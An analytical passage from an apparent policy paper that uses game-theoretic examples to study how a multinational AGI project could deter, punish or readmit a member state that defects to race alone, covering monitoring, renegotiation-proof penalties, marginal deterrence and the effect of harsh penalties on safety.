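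Safety research during the pause makes a later race more survivable. After 6.1 months the leader would be willing to restart, so its threat to do so becomes credible. By month 10.4 the follower's catch-up time has become too short for monitoring to be worthwhile. On these assumptions, an agreement can hold for a little over four months, and nothing deters defection in the first 6.1 months.

Lower risk doesn't solve the problem. If the full-speed risk is 25%, a race between the two countries carries 28%, and the threat to restart is credible from the first day. But the countries then gain so little by avoiding a race that they will pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. The deterrent works best when a race is dangerous enough to be worth avoiding and still safe enough for a government to join. (Whether real partners would act on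 such a calculation while they were still unsure who was winning is another question.)

### Buying more time

Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation going until month 31.8. After that, a new breakout could not catch up before the 36-month pause ends. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start, because the countries could afford to deter a breakout only if the window were 13.8 months long.

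The countries could also commit to doing the same amount of safety research, and verify that along with the pause. In the simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Gan applies the same cut to the 10% risk in the game, which raises the payoff from cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Cooperation then lasts until month 25.5. The extra inspections would reduce this gain, but they would cancel it only if they raised the cost of monitoring by 27%.

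His example contains no penalty apart from the race itself. Suppose we add one, so that a country caught cheating also loses 1 unit, and assume that its rival would really impose this loss and could do so for free. The failure payoff drops from 1.0 to 0 and the break-even odds become

p* = (2.5 − 1.0 + 1) / (3.2 − 1.0 + 1) = 0.78.

A 22% chance of being caught is now enough. The critical window is ln(1/p*) divided by the most monitoring the countries will buy, which is 0.247/0.056, or about 4.4 months. In the main example, the follower's catch-up time doesn't fall to 4.4 months until about month 30.6.

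| Change to the example | Break-even odds | Critical window (months) | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 0.68 | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| Matched safety research | 0.73 | 5.4 | 25.5 |
| A penalty of 1 for a country that is caught | 0.78 | 4.4 | about 30.6 |

A much smaller penalty, about 0.36, would keep the agreement going until month 24. Raising the penalty above about 1.2 adds nothing, because the pause is scheduled to end before a breakout could succeed.

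Matched safety research raises the value of cooperating by only 0.1, but a penalty would have to be nearly 0.5 to gain the same amount of time, because the benefit is certain and the penalty might never be imposed. A better agreement also justifies spending more on monitoring.

However, a penalty can make the pause less safe. Because deterrence then requires less monitoring, the countries might cut monitoring at the start of the pause from 0.032 findings a month to 0.021. This would still deter a government with the payoffs they expected, but a government that went ahead anyway would succeed 78% of the time instead of 68%. Keeping the original monitoring and adding the penalty would be safer. A penalty of 1.2 would then deter even the follower that valued control at 6.

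The penalty helps less when the follower is nearly the leader's equal. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, a penalty of 1 makes an agreement barely possible at the start, because the 4.4-month window is the shortest that works. For two equal countries where a 12-month lead is decisive, the penalty extends cooperation from month 12.4 to about month 21. In the high-risk version, a penalty that applies only if the race resumes has no effect for the first 6.1 months, because the leader would not race.

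### What the example leaves out

In the game, a breakout succeeds when the follower passes the leader's halted programme unnoticed, which is a weaker kind of success than a decisive advantage. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes a leader that waits out all 36 months. But the leader then restarts and is still first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts, at month 39.6, because the follower's research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. The game therefore assumes that even a temporary lead is very valuable, perhaps because its holder can use it at once. If only a lasting lead counts, 68% overstates what the follower can expect from a breakout.

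The model also rules out any punishment after a successful breakout. A cheater that goes unnoticed through the window keeps its 3.2 whatever its rival learns later. If it could still suffer some losses after that, less monitoring would be enough to deter it.

The model has only two countries, so it leaves out disagreement among members about the evidence. Members of a larger project could share the cost of monitoring, but they might take longer to agree on a response, and in the main example each month of delay shortens cooperation by about four months. Findings in the game are also public and always true, so no loyal member is falsely accused.

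Gan also solves the game for a single round of decisions, though he notes that regular renewals could make cooperation easier, as repeated rounds do in RAND's model. Even when monitoring is cheap and the threat to restart is credible, racing remains a possible outcome. If each country expects the other to cheat, each does best by cheating too, and an agreement that could have held for 18.9 months breaks down on the first day.

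## Whether partners will punish before they know who is winning

A partner that learns of a defection usually has to choose its response before anyone knows whether the bid will succeed. If it imposes sanctions, it helps punish a weakened rival if the bid fails, but makes an enemy of a state that nobody can restrain if the bid succeeds. The leader in Gan's example faces a milder version of this choice, since it restarts its programme only if the control it would regain outweighs the cost and the added risk.

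### While the outcome is open

Let b be what a partner gains from having punished a defector that fails, such as a share of its lost markets and a warning to other members. Let k be what the sanctions cost the partner, and r the retaliation it suffers if the defector wins. Punishing during the bid is better than doing nothing when

(1 − p)b − k − pr > 0,

where p is now the partner's own estimate of the defector's chance of success. Solving for p gives

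p < (b − k) / (b + r).

With the illustrative values b = 10, k = 2 and r = 30, the partner will punish only if p is below 8/40, or 0.2. In the baseline example, a penalty of 50 would deter a member whose chance of success was as high as 0.6. Between 0.2 and 0.6, the threat would deter a member who believed it, but the partners would not want to carry it out while the bid was under way. Below 0.2 they would carry it out, but the member would stay even without a penalty. The cutoff for punishing equals the cutoff for staying without a penalty only because of the invented numbers, though partners will generally be most willing to punish the members with the least reason to leave.

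| Change to the example | Partner punishes if p is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Sanctions cost the partner nothing (k = 0) | 0.25 |
| Larger gain from punishing (b = 25) | 0.42 |
| Milder retaliation (r = 10) | 0.40 |
| No extra retaliation (r = 0) | 0.80 |

Making the sanctions cheaper hardly helps, because the partner's main worry is retaliation. Retaliation here means only the extra harm a victorious defector would do to a partner that had punished it, compared with a neutral one. Delaney argues that China would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty after gaining a decisive advantage, because little that Washington said beforehand could bind it afterwards. A partner that expects the winner to treat everyone equally badly has no retaliation to fear, and in the example it would punish at any p below 0.8. A defector therefore has a motive to promise that it will spare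 neutral partners. It could break the promise later, but a frightened government might still prefer that promise to certain hostility.

The partners' estimate of p can differ from the defector's, which affects whether the threat works. If an overconfident member puts its chance of success at 0.5 while its partners put it at 0.15, the partners are willing to punish it. A penalty of 30 is then enough to deter the member, but only if it knows that their estimate is so low. If it assumes that they share its optimism, it will expect them not to punish it.

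A partner can also avoid the risk of retaliation by waiting. If the bid has even odds of success, sanctioning the defector during the bid is worth 5 − 2 − 15 = −12 to the partner. If the partner instead waits until the defector has clearly failed before punishing it, the partner gains 8 half the time, for an average of 4. Waiting is always better unless early sanctions make the bid less likely to succeed. A penalty imposed only after failure would then be quite credible, provided that the partners still wanted to impose it and could tell when the bid had failed.

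### Leniency after a clear failure

A defector whose bid has failed can offer its trained models, its data centres and its knowledge of which methods don't work in return for readmission. If punishing it is worth 8 units to the partners and its research is worth 15, they gain more by forgiving it.

A member that expects to be forgiven has more reason to gamble. Suppose it expects to rejoin the project after a failed bid, on terms worth 55. Its break-even probability of success is then (60 − 55)/(100 − 55), or 0.11, compared with 0.2 if its partners kept it out without further penalty.

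Economists call a punishment renegotiation-proof if the parties would not agree to drop it when the time came. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, explain the problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round both players get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they both cheat. A player that cheats alone gets 3 and its victim gets −1. The usual threat is that one act of cheating will end cooperation for good. But once someone has cheated, both players would get 0 in every later round if they carried out the threat and 2 if they went back to cooperating, so the cheater can propose that they forget the matter. The threat does not deter a player that expects the others to "let bygones be bygones", as Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011) write in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*.

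Farrell and Maskin's solution is a punishment that benefits the victim. After cheating, the offender must cooperate for a round while the victim cheats, so the offender gets −1 and the victim 3. Then both go back to cooperating. The victim will not waive this penance, because 3 is better than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation. The offender accepts it because refusing would bring 0 now and the same penance in the next round. A player who cheats or refuses the penance therefore gains 1 in the current round and loses 3 in the next. Neither choice brings an overall gain as long as the players value the next round at least a third as much as this one.

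Farrell conjectured in 1983 that no cooperation would survive renegotiation in the prisoner's dilemma. *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* disproved this by constructing equilibria in which the punisher gains from punishing. These equilibria require exactly as much patience as the threat to end cooperation for good, so in this game the players lose nothing by ruling out punishments that hurt them both. But as in RAND's game, cooperation fails if AGI is too likely to arrive before the next round.

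In other games, fewer agreements survive renegotiation. When two firms collude on price, Farrell and Maskin find that the agreement survives only if each firm gets almost a third of the profits. When they collude on quantities, each needs just over a ninth. A firm with a tiny share has little to lose, and it is hard to make it worse off without hurting its rival. Under Forethought's design, the eight founders other than the United States would hold 15% of the equity between them. Farrell and Maskin's results cover only two players, but they suggest that such small members would be hard to deter by exclusion alone.

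Farrell and Maskin's general theorem gives sufficient conditions for an agreement to survive renegotiation. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in the proof and repaired it by making the conditions slightly stricter. The prisoner's dilemma example does not depend on the faulty step, because one can check its payoffs directly.

### Penalties that pay the punisher

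Partners in a joint project can gain from punishing a defector if they continue without it and divide its share among themselves. Each partner would then lose something by readmitting the defector on its old terms. If the share is worth 20 units to the partners, they will refuse to return it in exchange for research worth 15 but will accept research worth 25. This penalty therefore holds best against a defector that learned little on its own.

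The baseline failure payoff, F = 50, already includes the lost share, so redistributing that share adds nothing to S. It does keep F from rising to 55, as it would if the defector could easily return. To raise the break-even odds above 0.2, the partners need a further penalty that they would also want to collect.

Partners may be more willing to punish a defector if the punishment is a fine paid to them. According to *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013), a cartel that makes a cheating firm compensate its rivals is harder to talk out of punishing than one that threatens a price war, which is costly for every member. But the offender has to be willing to pay, so the rivals need a backup punishment that works without its consent, and they may be tempted to renegotiate that one. The partners of a failed defector would be in the same position. Suppose that staying in the project is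 worth 60 to the defector, winning is worth 100, and failing is worth 50 without sanctions and 20 with them. If it expected sanctions, a failed defector would accept readmission on harsh terms worth 30, handing over its research and taking a smaller share, and the partners would profit from the deal. Defecting would then break even at a success probability of (60 − 30)/(100 − 30), or about 0.43. If the defector did not believe its partners would impose sanctions, it would refuse any terms worth less than 50, and the break-even probability would be at most 0.2.

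Leniency of this kind is compatible with deterrence because the defector still ends up well below a loyal member. Free pardons are the danger. (Partners might also offer leniency to persuade a defector to stop while its bid is still running, which is a different bargain.)

For smaller breaches the partners could use the rule that Heitzig and colleagues propose for climate agreements. When a member contributes less than it owes, the rule raises its obligation for the next period and lowers everyone else's, so that the total stays the same:

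new obligation = target + (own shortfall − average shortfall) × factor.

Suppose three members each owe 10 units of computing and one of them delivers only 7. Its shortfall is 3 and the average shortfall is 1. With a factor of 2, its next obligation rises by twice the difference, to 14, and the other two owe 8 each. The other two would not want to forgive it, because their own obligations would go back up to 10. The Kyoto Protocol also made a country repay its shortfall, with 30% on top, but did not reduce what the others owed. Under that rule, total contributions after a shortfall would be higher than is worthwhile, which gives everyone a reason to renegotiate.

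Heitzig and colleagues prove that no member or group of members gains by departing from the rule Heitzig and colleagues propose, provided that everyone can see what each member contributed and that marginal costs are equal. The rule is suited to punishing a member that holds back chips or diverts some computing to its own use, but not a state that has left the project, because that state has no obligations that the others can raise.

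With many partners, a defector might try to strike separate deals. It could offer its research to the Netherlands alone, for example, in return for chip-making machines. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their concepts are adequate for more than two players, because a smaller group could renegotiate by itself. But Asheim and Holtsmark (2009), in *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation*, show that a fully efficient agreement among many countries can meet Farrell and Maskin's test if the members are patient enough. Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, find that renegotiation does not weaken punishment by many partners when everyone can observe what everyone else does. That would be a good reason for partners to publish their dealings with a defector, including any licences they grant it.

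The partners could also make forgiveness harder to agree on. Farrell and Maskin assume that a renegotiation wipes out the original agreement. They also describe an approach by de Marzo in which any player may insist on the original terms at any time, and harsh punishments then survive far more often. In a joint project, this approach would give every partner a veto over readmission. But one hostile partner could then block a settlement that was good for the rest, including one that would bring a dangerous programme back under inspection.

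### Telling "failed" from "not yet"

All of this assumes that the partners know the bid has failed. A government that has worked on AGI for two years without success may be stuck or a month away from it. Unless it gives up openly, the partners can only infer failure from the time that has passed.

Suppose they think there is an even chance that the defector's approach works at all, and that if it does, success comes at a rate of once a year. The chance that the approach works, given that t years have passed without success, is

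e^(−t) / (1 + e^(−t)).

This probability falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 after a year. After about 17 months it reaches 0.2, the level at which the partners in the example are willing to punish. By then, three quarters of the bids that were going to succeed would already have done so. If success came at a rate of 0.3 a year, the partners would have to wait more than four and a half years. They would be right to wait, given their payoffs, but sanctions that begin so late do the defector little harm during the contest.

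The defector can also influence its partners' estimate of how close it is to success. If they can hurt it but not stop its bid, it gains by appearing close to success, because they will be afraid to start punishing it, though boasting can backfire, as the Soviet missile claims of the 1950s did. If they can still stop the bid, it gains by appearing harmless. So neither a burst of visible progress nor a quiet year is good evidence of how close it is. Even accurate data would be hard to interpret, since AI research can accelerate for a while without becoming self-sustaining.

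Delaney describes a related difficulty for a country that wants to stop a rival from building superintelligence. A nuclear attack is a distinct event, but no single step in AI development clearly justifies a response. The rival can add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually, so that there is never an obvious moment to act. Delaney sees two partial answers. A threat with no fixed trigger can still deter, much as Russia does not know exactly which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down its aircraft. The country can also start with small measures against its rival, which show where its limits lie.

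Partners in a project could do better by writing the trigger for sanctions into the treaty before anyone leaves. They might agree that a member which carries out a large training run outside the project counts as a failed defector after 18 months unless it has returned, and that sanctions then begin unless two-thirds of the partners vote against them. A fixed date spares them an argument about whether the bid has failed. But the defector might be about to win on that date, and the partners would consider that when they voted.

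### Acting early for fear of losing the chance

The case for waiting leaves out what partners would lose if the defector won, even if they had stayed neutral. A partner that expects to lose everything may prefer a risky response now to no chance to respond later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the dangers of an AGI race for this reason. A country that believes AGI would give its rival a decisive advantage has an incentive to attack first, particularly if the rival cannot credibly promise not to dominate it.

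Suppose in the example that if the defector wins, a partner loses all 60 units it gets from the project, in addition to any retaliation. Each percentage point that sanctions take off the defector's chance of success is then worth 1 unit to the partner: 0.6 from the loss it avoids, 0.3 from the retaliation it avoids, and 0.1 from a better chance of collecting b. Sanctions that hurt the defector without lowering its chance of success were worth −12 at even odds, so sanctions that also lower that chance by more than 12 points are better than doing nothing.

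An embargo on chips might be strong enough. In the earlier example of a contest that unfolds over time, an embargo halved the success rate from 0.3 to 0.15 a year, which lowers the chance of eventual success from 50% to 33%. The partner gains 17 units from that reduction, so the embargo is worth about 5 to it overall. Waiting for a clear failure is worth 4, and only if the partner then punishes the defector. So a partner's fear that the defector will win can make early action credible at odds where a penalty that only hurts the defector is not.

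Each partner has less reason to punish early when the work is shared. If eight partners each contribute an eighth of the embargo's effect, one partner's participation lowers the defector's chance of success by only about two percentage points. Joining is then worth about −10 to that partner, although all eight are better off if they all join. They would need a way to make participation mutual, such as an embargo that takes effect only when enough of them have signed.

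Early action becomes more dangerous when the partners are unsure whether anyone has defected. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies shifts in power that come from a state's decision to arm, rather than from economic growth. If a rival can see that decision perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming, and peace holds. If the decision may go unseen, the state is tempted to arm in secret so that its rival finds out too late to stop it. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over suspected weapons of mass destruction that inspectors afterwards could not find.

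The same logic would apply to a member suspected of running a secret programme. Suppose the programme would have an even chance of success, and a partner would lose 60 if it succeeded. A measure certain to stop the programme is then worth 30 to the partner if the suspicion is correct. If the partner loses 20 by using the measure, whether or not the programme exists, it should act only when it is at least two-thirds sure. If it loses only 6, a suspicion of one in five is enough, but at that level four out of five targets would be loyal members. Effective countermeasures that do little harm to the partner using them therefore make the threat against real defectors more credible, but they also raise the risk of false accusation, which makes staying in the project less valuable. Good inspection can make the threat more credible while reducing false accusations.

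Two further models suggest that governments will often wait anyway. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities instead of knowing them in advance. Shifts in power still cause wars, but fewer than the standard models predict, because a government that is unsure whether its rival will pull ahead has less to gain by fighting now. Delaney adds that, in practice, a government may also wait because it fears escalation or expects to catch up by copying the leader. He still thinks China would probably act if it expected an American superintelligence to disempower it.

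Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that imperfectly observes another's nuclear programme. Without a deal, it waits until the bomb seems imminent, and only then attacks. Because progress and discovery both depend on chance, the model predicts that some states will get the bomb by surprise, that there will be crises over how far a programme has got, and that some wars will be mistaken. Bas and Coe report that the historical record fits this pattern, with most outcomes depending on the programme's progress and on what intelligence agencies believed about it. They also find that slowing a programme down or monitoring it better can encourage proliferation. Part of the reason may be that an observer that trusts its monitoring can wait longer.

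Waiting until the last moment works only if something can still stop the bid then. In the example, once the defector's chance of success has risen to 0.9, a response is worth −28 to a partner before counting its effect on that chance, so it must lower the chance by more than 28 percentage points to be worthwhile. An embargo on new chips would do little by then, because the defector already has most of the computing power it needs. A kill switch might be enough if the defector had not yet disabled it. An attack on its data centres might also be enough, but it could start a war.

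## How harsh penalties affect a defector that has already begun

Once a government has left the project, it chooses between continuing its bid and giving up, and a penalty for failure makes giving up worse. The threat that deters members from leaving can therefore also deter a defector from giving up, even after it has learned that its bid will probably fail.

In the illustrative payoffs, success is worth 100, staying 60 and a fully punished failure 0. Suppose a government starts with an even chance of success, and its early work will show whether that chance is 0.9 or 0.1, with either result equally likely. If the partners punish giving up like any other failure, stopping is worth 0 and going on is worth at least 10, so the government goes on whatever it learns. Leaving is therefore worth 50, the average of 90 and 10, which is less than the 60 from staying, so the penalty deters the government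 from leaving.

Some governments will leave the project despite harsh penalties, perhaps because they value winning more than their partners assumed. If such a defector learns that its bid will probably fail, it will continue anyway and fail nine times out of ten. Until then, the remaining partners face a rival programme that has almost nothing to lose.

### Marginal deterrence

Economists have studied a general version of this problem in criminal law. Becker noted that severe sentences can save on policing, but Stigler pointed out in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) that offenders also decide how far to go. If a thief would lose his hand for stealing five dollars, he might as well steal $5,000. The extra penalty for doing extra harm is called marginal deterrence, and it falls to zero when a small offence already carries the maximum penalty.

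A defector from a joint AGI project may begin with an undeclared training run, then copy the project's weights, disable the kill switches on its soil and turn inspectors away. If its partners can impose at most 50 units of penalties in total and use all 50 on the training run, they have none left for the later steps. They can punish those steps only if the penalty for the first is less than 50.

Stigler concluded that expected penalties should rise with the offender's gains, so that nobody profits by committing the larger crime. Ordinary policing partly achieves this because the state searches harder for people who commit worse crimes. A defector's expected penalty instead shrinks as its chance of success grows. A penalty on failure therefore does least to discourage the steps that bring the defector closest to a decisive advantage.

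If early steps are punished lightly, some members will commit small breaches that a harsher rule would have prevented. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, find this tradeoff worthwhile. In their model, the expected penalty for less harmful acts should rise more slowly than the harm, and the law should permit some very minor acts. A treaty could apply this by letting members train small models freely and imposing a modest fine for a breach that a member corrects at once.

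### Gambling for resurrection

Leaders who expect punishment for a failed war sometimes keep fighting in the hope that their luck will change. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke 1994) models citizens who know less than their leader about whether a war is wise, so they judge the leader by the result. Removing leaders who lose deters reckless wars, but it also leads a losing leader to continue a war that well-informed citizens would end, because making peace would mean losing office.

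Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that the gamble does not depend on secrets. Their leaders care only about staying in office, which takes the support of more than half of n people. If each person supports the leader with probability s, the leader's chance of survival is approximately

Φ(√n × (s − 1/2)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier for leads. With n = 200 and s = 0.4, the chance is about 8%. Now let the leader take a gamble that leaves s at either 0.3 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average outcome is the same, but the chance of survival is about 25%, because 0.3 is hardly worse than 0.4 for a leader who was going to lose office anyway. A leader whose support was at 0.6 would refuse the same kind of gamble.

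Their case is Germany in the winter of 1916–17. Its leaders thought they could not hold out much longer and believed a peace without gains would bring down the monarchy. Britain's terms included full reparation and an end to the rule of the "Prussian military caste". On 9 January 1917 Germany chose unrestricted submarine warfare, although its leaders knew this would probably bring the United States into the war, as it did three months later. British ministers had known that Germany would reject their terms and might turn to its submarines. One case can only illustrate the mechanism. The German naval staff had also promised that submarines would defeat Britain within months, so optimism may have mattered as much as desperation.

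A government that has bet its survival on a private AGI programme could be in the same position. The partners might offer terms much better for the country than probable failure, and the leader might still refuse because giving up would end his career. Goemans and Fey point out that voters would do better if they could promise not to punish a leader who starts from a bad position, but that nobody would believe the promise.

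### Speed and safety

A desperate defector can also change how it runs its programme. Suppose after the bad news it can keep working carefully, with a 10% chance of success, or hurry and skip safety tests. Hurrying brings a 30% chance of an accident that leaves it with nothing. Without an accident, it succeeds 20% of the time, so its overall chance of success is 14%.

| Penalty for failure | Careful programme | Hurried programme |
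|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 42 |
| 25 | 32.5 | 28 |
| 50 | 10 | 14 |

Without a penalty, an accident would destroy the 50 units that the defector keeps when it fails, so it is careful. Under the full penalty it will lose those units anyway, and the extra four points of success make hurrying worthwhile. The switch happens at a penalty of about 38. (A defector that feared losing control of its AI more than it feared punishment would be careful for longer.)

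The idea that higher stakes lead to less safety goes back to one of the first formal models of an AI race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which became a journal article in 2016, let n teams each choose a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to the others, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The number e, which they call enmity, is the gap between winning and losing. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, and no team knows even its own, each team chooses

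s = μ/(en),

or full safety if this is more than 1.

A penalty on the loser raises e. On the illustrative scale, a disaster is worth 0 and losing without a penalty is worth half as much as winning, so e = 0.5. A penalty of 50 makes losing as bad as a disaster, so e = 1. With two teams and μ = 0.5, this penalty lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 75%.

That version assumes that both teams would suffer the penalty. When capabilities are public, the penalty lowers safety in this model even if only the weaker team would suffer it. The leading team picks the highest safety level at which the runner-up has no reason to undercut it, which equals the leader's lead divided by e. If a joint project were 0.2 ahead of a defector, it could choose a safety level of 0.4 with no penalty. If it threatened the defector with a penalty of 50, it could choose only 0.2, because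 the defector would take more risk to avoid losing.

Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams into joint projects, partly to reduce enmity. Defection undoes the merger, and a harsh penalty then increases enmity. Teams in their model cannot drop out of the race, however, so the model fits a defector that cannot return to the project better than one that can.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study rival states that can deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. When hostility between the rivals is moderate, or the state that is behind has little capability, that state holds off on deploying anything risky unless it draws level with the leader. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it cuts corners on safety to gamble for the advantage, and the shared risk falls when it catches up. A failed or failing defector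 that took the project's knowledge with it would probably be a capable laggard, and the penalty would make the rivalry hostile.

Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state may give up when it learns it is far behind. But it will do so only if conceding is better for it than carrying on, and a maximum penalty for having tried makes conceding no better.

People in a laboratory race also seem to take more risks when they are losing, though the evidence is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved them one step. Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance that they would suffer a setback if they won or tied. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from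 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose unsafe development. Players who were behind chose it more often, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and was significant in only one of the two fullest statistical models. The strongest predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the opponent had just made one.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the speed, as opposed to the safety effort, of three competing companies. A company will accept another month of delay only if the month cuts the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by more than a threshold, which is 8.3% in the baseline. The contest to win the market accounts for 7.5 points of that threshold. In the baseline, the companies put half of their computing into making AI more capable, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If the prize depends half as strongly on arriving early,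 they put in 8% and the risk is 49%. If it depends twice as strongly, they put in 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk is 81%.

A penalty for losing has a similar effect in Gan's formula. The winner in his baseline ends up with four times as much as a loser. If a penalty halved what losers keep, the hurdle would rise to about 11%, enough to push all three companies to the 95% limit. Gan's scenarios are invented and involve companies rather than states, and he holds each company's spending on safety fixed.

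Partners might try to reduce the danger by giving the defector their safety research. In Gan's model, requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5% lowers the risk from 75% to about 54%. The risk would fall further if the companies did not respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that such responses weaken or even reverse safety improvements when rivals are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. A defector that is already taking every risk has less room to respond this way, so safety research would be more likely to help.

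### Paying a defector to come back

Now suppose the partners let a defector return if it gives up before its bid has failed, and that returning is worth R to it. After good news it continues its bid, which is worth 90, more than any return. After bad news it returns if R is above 10. In that case, leaving the project is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × R.

| Payoff from returning, R | After bad news | Value of leaving | Is leaving better than staying (60)? |
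|---|---|---|---|
| No return | Goes on | 50 | No |
| 20 | Returns | 55 | No |
| 30 | Returns | 60 | Equal |
| 40 | Returns | 65 | Yes |

A payoff of 40 for returning is too high to deter defection, even though a loyal member gets 60. The defector can leave, find out whether its approach works, and come back for 40 if it doesn't. A payoff between 10 and 30 deters the defector from leaving but still brings it back if it learns that its approach doesn't work.

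Such a range exists whenever the final penalty would deter the member if it had no way back. The width of the range is the margin by which that penalty deters, divided by the chance of bad news. Here that is (60 − 50)/0.5, or 20 units. If the partners took only 30 units from a failed defector, leaving would be worth 60 even without an offer, so there would be no room for one. The partners can therefore be lenient to a defector that turns back, and still deter defection, only if they would severely punish one that doesn't. This is another case of marginal deterrence.

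The right offer depends on how much the early work reveals. If it only moved the odds to 0.7 or 0.3, a defector with bad news would expect 30 from going on, and offers between 30 and 50 would work. An offer of 20 would not bring the defector back. An offer of 40 would both deter and bring it back, but would fail to deter in the first example. The two ranges share only 30, where the member is indifferent, so partners that cannot tell which case they face would do better to raise C, which widens both ranges. If C were 65, the ranges would be 10 to 40 and 30 to 60, and any offer between 30 and 40 would work in both cases.

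A member that defected in secret can also return by shutting the programme down, destroying the records and saying nothing. If its partners find the remains with probability d and then take everything, quitting quietly is worth (1 − d) × 60. With d = 0.4 that is 36, so even a member that expects no mercy would do better to try it. With d = 0.7 it is 18, and an offer of between 18 and 30 would make confession the better choice. Inspectors therefore must be able to find programmes that have already ended. Without a lawful return, a harsh penalty mainly encourages secret defectors to hide the evidence. Secrecy also makes restraint harder for others, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where hidden capabilities make it more difficult for two rivals to keep to a slower pace.

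The defector also has to believe the offer. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose research risks permanent disaster. Stopping would end the risk and let both keep the profits from what they have already built. Yet if they have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With enough trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small. A defector that suspected a trap might likewise keep going even when returning would be better for everyone. Partners could reduce this suspicion by writing the terms into the treaty, which would also make it harder for them to forgive too much.

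The partners might limit the offer to a first departure. Stigler argued that a first offence may be almost accidental and that a state learns more about an offender's habits the longer it watches him. A member that returns and then leaves again has shown that the terms were too good. Leaders may care more about staying in office than about their country's payoff, so the terms could include concessions that are minor for the partners, such as letting the government present its return as a merger of two programmes.

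### Leniency for cartels

Competition authorities offer price-fixing firms a similar bargain. A firm already in a cartel faces heavy fines if caught, so it has reason to keep quiet, just as a defector has reason to keep going. Since 1978, the US Justice Department has offered leniency to firms that confess, but at first it kept the right to refuse and received only about one application a year. In 1993 it made leniency automatic for the first firm to come forward before an investigation began, and applications rose to more than one a month.

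The economist Nathan Miller estimated in 2009, from 20 years of American cases, that the reform reduced the rate at which cartels formed by 59% and raised the rate at which the authorities detected them by 62%. Nobody can count hidden cartels, so Miller inferred both figures from the number of cartels discovered over time, which jumped after the reform and then fell below its earlier level. A change in how hard prosecutors looked for cartels could have produced some of that pattern.

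Leniency can also backfire, as an offer of 40 does in the example. In 2003, Massimo Motta and Michele Polo showed that leniency may encourage firms to collude by lowering expected fines, but still favoured it where an authority had few resources. In a laboratory experiment that Maria Bigoni and colleagues published in 2012, leniency deterred more cartels from forming but made the surviving ones more stable. Offering defectors a way back could similarly draw in those whose programmes were going badly and leave the partners to face those whose programmes were going well.

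The American antitrust leniency program resembles a return payoff in the middle of the range, because a firm that confesses escapes criminal fines but can still owe damages to its customers. The program depends on heavy penalties for everyone else and a real fear of detection.

The comparison with cartels is weakest on the pressure to confess quickly. Only the first firm to confess gets full leniency, so each member of a cartel worries that another will confess before it does. A state that defects alone has no accomplice who might do this. The nearest equivalents are the people and companies its programme needs, such as researchers, cloud providers and chip suppliers. If the partners promised immunity and a new job to the first of these insiders to report a secret programme, the government running it would have a reason to confess before one of its own engineers reported it.

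## Losses that reach a defector even if it succeeds

A heavy penalty for failure deters members from leaving, but it also gives a defector whose bid is going badly a reason to continue. Making success less valuable avoids this problem. For example, a defector that faces the full penalty and has a 10% chance of success left expects 10 units from continuing if success is worth 100, but only 7 if success is worth 70.

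Success is worth less to a defector if it might lose control of its AI, if it might get only a partial lead, or if its former partners would damage its programme before it succeeds. One recent proposal would also have the AI deny the defector its gains.

### Losing control of the system

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a defector with a decisive advantage has a 15% chance of losing control of the AI behind it. A fully punished failure is worth 0, and losing control is worth −100 because it could mean the end of the state. Success is then worth 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 100 = 70. Under a penalty of 50, the break-even odds rise from 0.6 to 60/70, or about 0.86. Without a penalty, they rise from 0.2 to 0.5. (The earlier breakdown of p into five steps treated losing control as an ordinary failure. Here it is a separate and much worse outcome, so p covers only the other four steps.)

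| Chance of losing control | Value of success, V | Break-even odds, no penalty | Break-even odds, penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 90 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 15% | 70 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 20% | 60 | 1 | 1 |

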